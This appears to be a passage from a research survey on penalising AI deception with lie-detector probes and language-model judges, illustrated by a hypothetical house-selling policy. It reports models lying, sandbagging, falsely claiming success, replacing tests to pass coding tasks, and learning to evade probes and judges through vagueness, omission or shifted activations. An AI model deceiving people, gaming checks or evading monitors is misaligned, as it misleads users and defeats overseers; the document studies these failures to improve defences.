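Belief misalignment doesn't depend on what the speaker knew. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that have to recognise lies in the narrower sense of a model contradicting its own belief. They asked models a question neutrally, then again under pressure, such as an assigned role or a threat, and counted a changed answer as a possible lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

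When GPT-5 reviewed the possible lies a second time with the facts available, it changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the doubtful cases involved sycophancy. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it, and the original labels counted every change towards it as a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on all of them. Training raised AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On new types it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 with a prompt alone.

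The last column shows what these figures mean for a penalty. It gives the penalty needed to cancel a gain of 1 from lying if the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width and the developer accepts a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Lies flagged | Penalty λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large prompted model | 0.98 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned, familiar lies | 0.95 | 75% | 1.4 |
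| Fine-tuned, new lies | 0.75 | 24% | 5.1 |
| Fine-tuned, new lies | 0.70 | 18% | 7.5 |

With a fine-tuned judge and λ = 2, familiar kinds of lies would earn less reward than honesty, but new kinds would earn more. The risk is greatest for lies that look unlike the training examples. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging, while training on false denials of one ability helped them detect false denials of another. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each type of lie.

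The large model's score is much better, but it partly measures agreement with GPT-5, the language model that supplied the labels. The score won't reveal mistakes that both models make. Hopkins and colleagues checked GPT-5's labels against one person's on at most ten examples per category. GPT-5 agreed with the person on eight of ten factual lies, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 49% to 94%.

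Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". One possible reason is that a model playing a role stays in character when someone questions it directly. The third-person prompt also let the model explain its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 100, while the simplest self-report allowed only a one-letter answer, so some of the advantage may come from the extra reasoning.

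### When the judge can't see the reasoning

*Did you lie* gives evidence of how much a judge depends on a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.5 Pro judged conversations in which models answered trivia questions honestly or lied, without seeing the instructions to lie. The paper reports its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. This was between 0.85 and 0.99 for nearly all the models that wrote out their reasoning, and between 0.52 and 0.60 for four older models that didn't (guessing gives 0.5).

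The judge could probably tell that many of the older models' answers were wrong. But it was instructed not to count honest errors as lies, and without the reasoning it had little evidence of what those models believed. Other differences between the compared models may also have contributed.

When a developer penalises lies about general knowledge, showing the judge the policy's reasoning makes the judge more accurate but gives the policy an incentive to hide incriminating thoughts. Without the reasoning, the judge may be close to guessing. The house task partly avoids this problem because the facts are in the seller's prompt, so the judge can assume that the seller has read them.

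Research groups also give judges contradictory rules. Hopkins and colleagues' rubric counts evasion and technically true but misleading statements as lies. *Did you lie* tells its judge not to count evasion or hedging as lying unless the model asserts something it believes to be false. A seller that answers a question about noise by praising the bakery is therefore lying under the first rubric but honest under the second. Training with the second rubric would favour changing the subject. The first might also penalise a seller that openly declines to discuss noise.

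### Errors in the tests themselves

Some of a judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on both lies that models were instructed to tell and lies they had learned in training. According to *Did you lie*, two established types of detector performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that 19 teams competed in July 2026 to build lie detectors, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

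In one part of Liars' Bench, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A model counts as lying if it answers correctly when the question looks harmless but wrongly when the user seems dangerous. *Did you lie* used another model to recheck the answer key on one model's samples, and the checking model disputed 13% of the labels for honest answers and 34% of those for lies. If the checking model was always right, a perfect detector would score (0.87 + 0.66)/2, or about 0.77, on these samples. The checking model also makes mistakes, so the true maximum score is uncertain.

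Even when the answer key is right, a wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried an earlier version of the same test on Gemma 3 27B. They told the model to answer with a single letter and that a wrong answer would stop a bioweapon. The model often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do.

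### Role-play

Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark, in which a secret service agent has to tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. The model wrote a scene with stage directions, in which the agent falsely assured the president that all was well. This would count as dishonest under the benchmark, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. When they told models in such scenarios to stop role-playing, the models nearly always dropped the character. But when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it hard to persuade it otherwise, so the prompt may have changed its belief.

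In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of role-play. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character it is playing, because a user sees the same false claim either way. They collected 8,916 responses involving 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers appeared under the same character prompt. These results are about probes, but a judge also needs a rule for whether false statements made in character count as lies.

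A judge could distort training whether it penalises or exempts false statements made in role-play. If it flags everything false that a character says, the policy may refuse to write fiction or interrupt it with disclaimers. Exempting all role-play, however, could let the policy lie through a character. For example, a policy selling a house might introduce itself as "Sunny Sam, who loves every house" and call a noisy street peaceful in Sam's voice. A safer exemption would apply only when the listener had asked for the fiction.

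### Honest mistakes and cautious answers

Judges can also mistake error for deceit. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors of sandbagging, including a trusted model that monitors another model's answers. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. A penalty based on its ratings would punish honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones, so a policy might avoid hard questions. But exempting everything that looks like a mistake would let deliberate errors go unpenalised. One of the models in *Did you lie* had learned to underperform in mathematics by choosing the most plausible-looking mistake.

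Confident wording can mislead a judge in the other direction. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents whose claims could be checked against a database. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 616 ended with the agent claiming success, for example by saying it had processed a refund that didn't exist. Advani tried five judges with five prompts, and also gave them the full task specification. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Confident phrases raised the judges' scores for completion by 0.27–0.36 points whether or not the agent had succeeded.

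A simple word-frequency classifier trained on the true outcomes reached 0.83 on new tasks. The text therefore contained some of the information needed to judge the outcomes, but the judges used it badly. They were asked whether the agent had completed the task, not whether it had lied, and some agents may have believed their own claims. Still, penalising a policy when a judge doubts its claims would encourage it to sound certain.

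Evidence on cautious wording is more mixed. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that a judge may give a misleading claim a low deception rating if it is hedged. However, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes language models giving low marks to sensible answers in mock job interviews when the answers began with "I try to". Those models were assessing candidates, not honesty, so this only suggests that an honesty judge might penalise caution.

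The effect on training could be large. Suppose the seller isn't sure whether the basement is dry. If the judge flags "I think so, but I'm not certain" 30% of the time and "Yes, it's dry" 5% of the time, then at λ = 2 the average penalty is 0.6 points for the cautious answer and 0.1 for the confident one. Training would remove the caution even if neither answer helped to sell the house.

Judges can also set the standard for disclosure too high. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used GPT-4.1 Mini to rate omission and fabrication. It sometimes rated omission higher than a person did because an answer left out some of the known facts, even though the user had everything they needed. A seller penalised by this judge might recite every detail of the house when asked about the garage. The judge also sometimes missed an omission when the answer contained a fabrication too.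 If the developer penalised each separately, a seller that had already told one lie could leave things out without a further penalty.

### How to test a judge before training

Because the policy can shift between kinds of answer, the developer would need the detection rate dᵢ for each kind of deception, including blunt lies, misleading truths and omissions. They would also need the false alarm rate fⱼ for each kind of honest answer, including mistakes, expressions of doubt and fiction the user requested. They should measure both rates on the policy's own answers, on the task where the penalty will apply.

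The labels should not come from another judge. The developer can use known facts to decide what is false and neutral questions to estimate what the policy believes. People who have read the conversation can say what they now believe, so a model doesn't have to guess. With about 450 examples of each kind, the developer could measure a false alarm rate near 5% to within two percentage points.

A penalty of size λ works only if (dᵢ − fⱼ)λ exceeds the gain from deceiving, where dᵢ is the rate at which the judge catches deception of kind i and fⱼ is the rate at which it wrongly flags honest answers of kind j. This must hold for every kind of deception and every kind of honest answer that might replace it. Suppose the judge catches 40% of misleading omissions, wrongly flags 20% of honest expressions of doubt and 5% of confident honest answers, and the gain from an omission is 1 point. Then λ must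 be above 5 for expressing doubt to score higher than the omission. But even at λ = 5, a confident answer scores 0.75 points more than an expression of doubt, so the policy would learn to hide its uncertainty. If no value of λ deters every kind of deception without creating a new distortion of this size, the judge isn't ready for training. If one does, the developer would still have to repeat the measurements as the policy changes.

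## Whether models learn to exploit the errors of probes and judges

Whether a detector stays accurate during training depends partly on the pattern of its mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is really good or bad, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of the output. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the house seller's lies. If the misses are random, the seller can't make a miss more likely by lying differently, but if the detector misses the lies that come with praise for the local schools, the seller can learn to praise the schools every time.

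Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and built errors into the checker that rewarded correct answers. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that such errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers but don't usually reverse it.

Systematic errors did more harm when they made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that a model reached a final accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write a program and make up its output.

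The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one. When they made it accept such answers on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate.

### Random errors and real ones

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the coding, medical and biography tasks described earlier. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers. They ran each condition with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. A coding run counted as a failure if more outputs cheated than solved the problem, or if the model largely stopped producing working programs. Every run without a detector failed.

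They then subtracted 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests, whenever a detector flagged an output. One detector was a probe trained on other kinds of deception, and another was a judge, Qwen3-235B. With either detector, most runs still ended in cheating. The artificial detectors with random errors worked better, even when they were no more accurate.

With the 90% accurate artificial detector, cheating averages 0.8 points whatever method the model uses, while an honest attempt averages about 1.25 at a 35% success rate. At the model's starting success rate of about 20%, an honest attempt would also have averaged 0.8, so honesty came to score higher partly because the model improved with practice. With a real detector, the model can raise the average for cheating by finding methods that the detector catches less often. A method caught only half the time would average 2 points.

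The comparison isn't quite fair to the real detectors, because accuracy combines two kinds of error. Before training, the judge classified 86% of programs correctly, but it flagged only 67% of those that cheated, along with 3.5% of the honest ones. At a 35% success rate, cheating gains 1.95 points, so a penalty of 3 deters it only if the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by more than 0.65. That difference was 0.64 for the judge and 0.41 for the probe, so both were too weak on average to deter cheating even before the policy learned to evade them.

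The artificial detector with 70% accuracy is a better comparison. Its margin was only 0.4, yet it did at least as well as the real detectors at preventing cheating and preserving performance. This suggests that the real detectors were also less effective because they had errors that the policy could exploit.

### Two kinds of evasion

A policy can evade a probe in two ways. In *semantic evasion*, the policy shifts towards outputs that the probe already misclassified before training. In *representation evasion*, the policy's activations change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues used the probe to score each output twice, first on the original model's activations and then on the trained model's. A low first score for a program that cheats indicates semantic evasion, and a drop from the first score to the second indicates representation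 evasion.

In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion followed once cheating was common. By then the drop in the probe's score averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this, even though the training program never calculated which activations would lower the score. The change was concentrated in the monitored layer and a nearby one. Probes on an early layer and two later ones showed no such drop, so a developer might still be able to use them, at least for a time.

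Training the probe on more relevant examples partly helped. Wong and colleagues built a second probe from the outputs of three runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, the model neither cheated nor shifted its activations. With seven other seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores fell by an average of 0.32 through changes in the activations, which a developer who looked only at the outputs would have missed.

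Judges read only text, so the policy can evade them only through what it writes. Over three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same outputs to three judges not used in training, whose accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. With so few runs, the margins of error are roughly 15 to 20 points either way, but all three judges clearly became less accurate. Different judges seem to share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

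GLM 5.1, the stronger judge, was harder to evade than Qwen3-235B, although it was no more accurate before training (85% against 86%). Policies trained against GLM 5.1 cheated less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B and about 12% for the untrained model. Letting the judges reason before scoring improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

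Developers can also retrain a judge on outputs that have fooled it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a fresh search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

### Weight, threshold and screening

Wong and colleagues set the penalty in the coding task to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing. They compared a fixed penalty for each flagged output with one proportional to the detector's score. They also changed the threshold and tried screening, which drops flagged outputs from the update.

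Light or rare penalties failed, and the policy didn't need to evade them. At half weight the penalty is 1.5 points, less than the 1.95 gained by cheating, so cheating would earn more reward than honesty on average even with a perfect detector. The strictest threshold caught only 13% of cheating in tests before training.

Stronger penalties reduced cheating but encouraged evasion of the probe. Wong and colleagues measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. When it was larger, fewer runs failed (a correlation of −0.65) and the activations shifted further away from the probe (a weaker correlation, 0.24 in absolute value).

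The strongest setting, a graded penalty at double weight, made 40% of runs degenerate, meaning that the model began to return trivial, empty or garbled programs that the probe scored close to zero. A graded penalty encourages this because it penalises honest programs too. Suppose an honest program compiles but fails the tests, earning 0.5 points, and gets a probe score of 0.3. At double weight it loses 1.8 points and ends with −1.3. A program that compiles but doesn't attempt the problem also earns 0.5 points, but its probe score of 0.03 leaves it with +0.32. If no attempt in the group passes, GRPO reinforces the useless program. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar loss of useful work when false alarms became more common at a high penalty weight.

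Lowering the threshold raised the probe's detection rate from 51% to 88%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 10% to 40%. In one run with the lower threshold, the model never started cheating, yet the probe flagged about 60% of its outputs at the start and almost none by step 400, because training had shifted the model's activations in a way that avoided false alarms. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on programs that cheated, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. Training had made an honest model harder to monitor, which would matter if it started cheating later.

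Screening avoided this problem. With a probe, it caused no shift in the activations, probably because flagged outputs are no longer penalised. But the policy could still learn to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. Screening also had no advantage over a penalty when used with judges.

Perfect screening also failed in four runs out of ten. Wong and colleagues dropped every program that replaced the tests and didn't solve the problem. They kept programs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem, as well as failed attempts to cheat. Training reinforced replacing the tests, and the model then did it on problems it couldn't solve. Similarly, a developer might screen out only the lies that win over a reluctant buyer. The seller would still earn its point after lying to buyers who needed no persuading, and could learn to lie to everyone.

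### Redesigned detectors for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues also reduced failures in the coding task without a detector, by replacing hard problems with easier ones. The model then solved 49% of problems at the start of training instead of 20%, and the share of runs that failed dropped from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training barely changed this result. The drop fits the finding that models stay honest more easily when honest answers often succeed.

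They then applied these lessons to the other two tasks by lowering the detectors' thresholds, using easier prompts, choosing a stronger judge, and replacing the probe's penalty with screening.

In the medical task, the original probe didn't reduce how often the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses, and the original judge reduced it only partly. Compared with training without a detector, the redesigned probe cut the rate of agreement by 22.4 percentage points and the redesigned judge by 23.2. Both reduced it to the level of a model trained without the extra reward for agreeing. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points with the probe and not at all with the judge. The probe's new threshold caught 75% of the sycophantic answers, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of the others. These false positives were tolerable because screening removed the flagged honest answers from training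 without penalising them.

In the biography task, the flawed reward gave detail double weight. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1. The detail score rises with the number of factual claims, up to 15, and the correctness score is the share of claims that a reference text supports.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
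| Double weight, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, redesigned judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Double weight, original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Double weight, redesigned probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The redesigned judge reduced the share of biographies padded with false details by 86.2 percentage points, but the policy trained with it was less accurate than the one trained with equal weights. Correcting the reward therefore worked better than penalising deception. The redesigned probe reduced padding by only 9 points. It had detected 68% of padded biographies in earlier tests but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

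Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed the cheating without reducing performance. The medical judge came closest, though the model had sometimes agreed with mistaken patients even before training. Wong and colleagues were more optimistic in an earlier abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, where they reported that the redesign cut cheating from 70–100% to 0% across seeds. In the November 2026 version, they say that some of the interventions returned cheating to its level before training.

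### Penalties that change during training

All these detectors stayed the same while the policy changed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead updated the list of penalised behaviours during training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor and, separately, to write stories. The main reward came from a reward model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer.

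Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one habit to a list each time, if the habit appears in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller judge then checks every response against the list, and the response loses 0.5 points for each habit it shows. A habit stays on the list until none of the sampled responses shows it. In the house seller example, the large model might find that in conversations that win viewings, the seller keeps mentioning "charm" when buyers ask about noise, and add a penalty for that.

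With the reward model alone, the counsellor's reward kept rising, but its score on an independent test of simulated counselling peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.39. With the evolving penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Ratings of the same conversations by two other judges that weren't used in training also indicated that the penalties helped. Story quality followed the same pattern.

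The penalties could curb a habit only after it had spread. Without penalties, the share of the counsellor's replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With them, the share grew at the same rate until a penalty covered that opening. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low level. In story writing, a penalty for excessive length was dropped from the list and had to be restored.

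Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself by retraining it on about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the habits they had found. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and the new policy trained against it exploited it too, mostly through different habits. This supports the case for updating a detector during training, but also suggests that there may always be another flaw for the policy to exploit.

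The list of penalties gives some sign that the policy moved from one habit to a similar one. Five of the 20 penalties for the counsellor are for unrequested explanations of how a technique works or why a symptom matters, and they entered the list at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The policy may have kept shifting to versions that the earlier penalties didn't cover, or the filter meant to remove duplicates may have let the same habit through several times.

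Nearly all the penalised habits are stylistic, such as asking several questions at once. A model that reads responses can detect a repeated phrase, but it can't detect a lie about the street without information that the street is noisy. Two of the penalties also discouraged hedging, which could train a model to leave out justified uncertainty. To use this method against deception, a developer would have to give the updating model the facts and check that the listed habits mislead people.

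### Testing larger models

Wong and colleagues studied a single small model. They expect that larger models may evade detectors in more sophisticated ways and may be harder to train probes for. Other research hasn't settled whether they are right. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies had tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

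Larger models could exploit the errors of probes and judges either more or less than smaller ones. They can write more convincing excuses, but they also solve more problems honestly, so they gain less from cheating. A comparison between sizes would therefore need harder tasks for larger models, so that all of them start with the same rate of honest success.

For each size, the experimenter should train some policies against real detectors and others against artificial ones that make random errors. The artificial detectors should match the real ones in detection rate and false alarm rate, rather than in overall accuracy, so that any difference between the two groups of policies would come from the pattern of the errors. Some judges should be weaker than the policy, some equally capable and some stronger. The models should come from several families, and at least one task should involve lying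 to a person about known facts. During training, the experimenter would measure each detector's two error rates on the policy's current outputs, and would also test probes and judges not used in training.

This would take a lot of compute, since each of Wong and colleagues' 670 runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours even with a 4-billion-parameter model. If the gap between real and random errors grew with the size of the policy, even against judges of equal capability, a detector's success on a small model would be weak evidence that it would work on a large one. If the gap stayed the same or shrank when the judge improved along with the policy, developers could hope to limit evasion by using judges at least as capable as the models they train.

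## Whether models turn to vagueness, omission or refusal to answer

The house seller can avoid a penalty on false statements by hedging, mentioning only the good points or saying nothing about the noise. The reward for these answers depends on what the judge scores and on what the buyer concludes when a seller avoids a question.

### Four answers under two judges

Suppose the street is noisy, and the buyer's chance of booking a viewing equals the probability they assign to the street being quiet, which starts at 30%. The truth lowers it to zero, a lie raises it to 100%, and silence leaves it unchanged. A vague answer, such as "many residents find it relaxing here", raises it to 70%.

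A falsehood judge flags 60% of lies and nothing else. A belief judge scores from 0 to 1 how wrong the buyer's beliefs are at the end. The penalty weight λ is 2 for both.

| Seller's answer | Buyer's final belief that the street is quiet | Reward with no penalty | Reward with falsehood judge | Reward with belief judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | 100% | 1 | −0.2 | −1 |
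| Vague answer | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Silence | 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

With the falsehood judge, lying is the seller's worst option, but a vague answer is the best, and even silence has a higher total than the truth. A heavier penalty or a better lie detector wouldn't change this, because neither affects the vague answer's total. With the belief judge, the total is (1 − λ) times the buyer's final belief, so the truth has the highest total whenever λ is above 1. Scoring the change in belief, as the belief misalignment measure does, would add the same amount to all four totals, so their order wouldn't change.

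But if the belief judge estimates the buyer's final belief after the vague answer at 30% instead of 70%, that answer gets a reward of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is more than the truthful answer gets.

### Buyers who treat silence as bad news

The vague answer earns 0.7 only if the buyer doesn't wonder why the seller avoided the question. A sceptical buyer would reason that a seller on a quiet street would have said so.

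*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this formally. A sender knows a value between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is high. The sender incurs a penalty for claiming a false value, and the penalty rises faster the bigger the lie. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, nearly every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts the claims, so an honest claim would lead the receiver to underestimate the value. When the penalty for lying is larger, senders exaggerate less.

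Kartik then lets the sender stay silent or name a range without penalty, provided the range includes the truth. A sceptical receiver treats silence as a value of 0, and "between 0.3 and 0.8" as 0.3. A vague answer then never earns the sender more than the truth. In the house example, the vague answer and silence would both earn 0, the same as honesty.

Simulated buyers may not be this sceptical. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, do not instruct theirs to suspect deception. A policy trained with such buyers could learn to gain reward by leaving things out, even if the omissions would not fool real buyers.

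### Vagueness and feigned ignorance in people

Experiments on people suggest that listeners are often too trusting. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010), pairs of participants decided whether to contribute to a shared project worth 0, 0.75 or 1.5. Only the leader knew the value. At 0.75, each earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who knew the value would earn 100 by letting the leader contribute alone. The leader therefore had a reason to hide the value.

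Some leaders had to name a single value, while others could name several or send a blank message. Neither group faced a fine for lying. When the value was 0.75, the leaders sent these messages.

| Message | Single values only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A single false value | 72% | 32% |
| Several values or blank | – | 40% |

Leaders used vague messages in place of lies, and the rate of precise truth-telling did not change. Most leaders said so when the value was 1.5, which should have made followers suspicious of vague messages. Leaders contributed and said "0.75 or 1.5" in only 15 games, and the value was 1.5 in two of them. Followers still contributed after 71% of these messages.

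Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017), in *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, tested the effect of a fine for lying. In each of ten rounds, an adviser had a 60% chance of learning whether an investment was good or bad. The adviser earned 11 points if the investor invested and 8 if not. The investor earned 12 points from a good investment, 3 from a bad one and 6 from not investing.

Advisers who hadn't learned the answer automatically sent a message saying they didn't know. In some groups, informed advisers could also send this message. In some groups, advisers who made a false claim about the investment lost 1 point if the investor went ahead, but feigning ignorance was never fined. The table shows what advisers did when they knew the investment was bad.

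| Options | Fine | Lied | Feigned ignorance | Told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie or truth | No | 70.3% | – | 29.7% |
| Lie or truth | Yes | 50.0% | – | 50.0% |
| Lie, truth or "don't know" | No | 62.8% | 11.4% | 25.8% |
| Lie, truth or "don't know" | Yes | 49.4% | 26.7% | 23.9% |

The fine increased truth-telling by 20 percentage points when advisers could only lie or tell the truth, but not when they could also feign ignorance. In the last five rounds with all three options, advisers told the truth more often with the fine than without it (25.0% against 18.3%), but chance could explain the difference.

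Even with the fine, lying about a bad investment earned advisers 9.78 points on average, compared with 8.92 for feigning ignorance and 8.11 for telling the truth, so money doesn't explain why advisers feigned ignorance. Khalmetski and colleagues conclude that people find feigned ignorance less uncomfortable than a direct lie. In their survey, 68% of the 147 respondents who thought the messages were lies considered the direct lie more serious.

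A policy trained only on these payoffs would behave differently. Investors went ahead after 92.5% of "good" messages, 38.7% of "don't know" messages and 3.7% of "bad" messages. At these rates, lying earns the most if the fine is below about 1.7 points and feigning ignorance earns the most above that, so telling the truth is never the most profitable choice. In practice, investors would probably become more suspicious as feigned ignorance spread. An investor who cares only about average earnings should stop trusting "don't know" once more than two thirds of the advisers with bad news are sending it. Below that level, enough of the advisers who say "don't know" really don't know for the message to be worth trusting. Feigned ignorance is less believable from the house seller if the buyer knows that the seller has the facts.

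People also prefer statements that they can later defend. *Malleable Lies* (2019) studied a television game show in which contestants told each other whether they would cooperate, with large sums at stake. Contestants whose statements were conditional or only implied cooperation were less likely to cooperate. In *Deceptive Communication* (2021), participants preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth. These preferences reflect human discomfort with lying. Reward training could produce similar behaviour without discomfort, but only if evasion earns more reward than lying. A chat model that has already learned to avoid plain lies might turn to evasion sooner than would be expected from the rewards alone.

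### Misleading wording after training on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's ratings or on the ratings of a model that imitates them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how RLHF changed the claims of the *RLHS* shopping assistant trained on customers' immediate ratings. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature a customer wanted, and a language model classified its answers. The table shows the percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after training.

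| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature | Said it was uncertain | Said the feature was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| No information | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Feature is missing | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Before training, the assistant expressed uncertainty in about a quarter of the cases where it knew the feature was missing. Training nearly eliminated this false uncertainty and removed most of the honest uncertainty, replacing both with confident positive claims. The house example predicts the same result when there is no penalty, because a plain lie then earns more than a vague answer.

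The training also made the assistant's wording more misleading. Liang and colleagues report that *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%, claims without evidence by 55.6%, and flowery language without substance by 39.8%. Weasel words, which are vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases", rose least, by 26.8%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were only about 8–10%.

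Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, did the most harm. Before training, customers' purchases were worth 0.49 less to them when the assistant paltered, holding the other three kinds of wording constant. After training, they were worth 0.89 less. Weasel words had a small harmful effect before training and no clear effect afterwards. A penalty on hedging would therefore miss the more harmful kind of evasion, because true statements can mislead without hedging.

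A conflict of interest can have similar effects without further training. When prompts asked models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, all four kinds of misleading wording became more common. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use of weasel words rose by 13.9%.

Penalising these kinds of wording directly would require better labels. People agreed little about which answers contained them, scoring 0.03–0.18 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language-model judge matched the majority's verdict in 70–90% of cases.

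### When declining to answer is honest

A model that declines a question it can't answer is being honest. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could encourage this on factual questions. Citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), they argue that rewarding only accuracy encourages guessing, because a guess might earn a reward and "I don't know" never does.

They compared two rewards using GRPO. A binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". A three-way reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of questions.

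| Training | Documents supplied | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 42.8 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the one trained with the binary reward, and 5.7 points fewer correct ones. Most of the extra refusals therefore replaced wrong answers.

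GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question, which helps explain this. If every answer in the group is either wrong or "I don't know", the three-way reward favours declining. If one answer is correct, it scores higher than declining, so training discourages the model from saying "I don't know" to a question it can answer. Wei and colleagues observed both effects during training.

The house seller's reward lacks this second effect. Under the falsehood judge, the truth about the noise earns 0, while a vague answer earns 0.7. The developer could add a bonus of more than 0.7 for stating the relevant fact correctly, if the judge has access to the fact. The bonus should depend on whether the answer tells the buyer what they asked, since a seller could otherwise collect it by reciting true but irrelevant details. Penalising every "I don't know" would be a poor substitute, because it would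 train the seller to guess when it doesn't have the answer.

### Telling honest uncertainty from evasion

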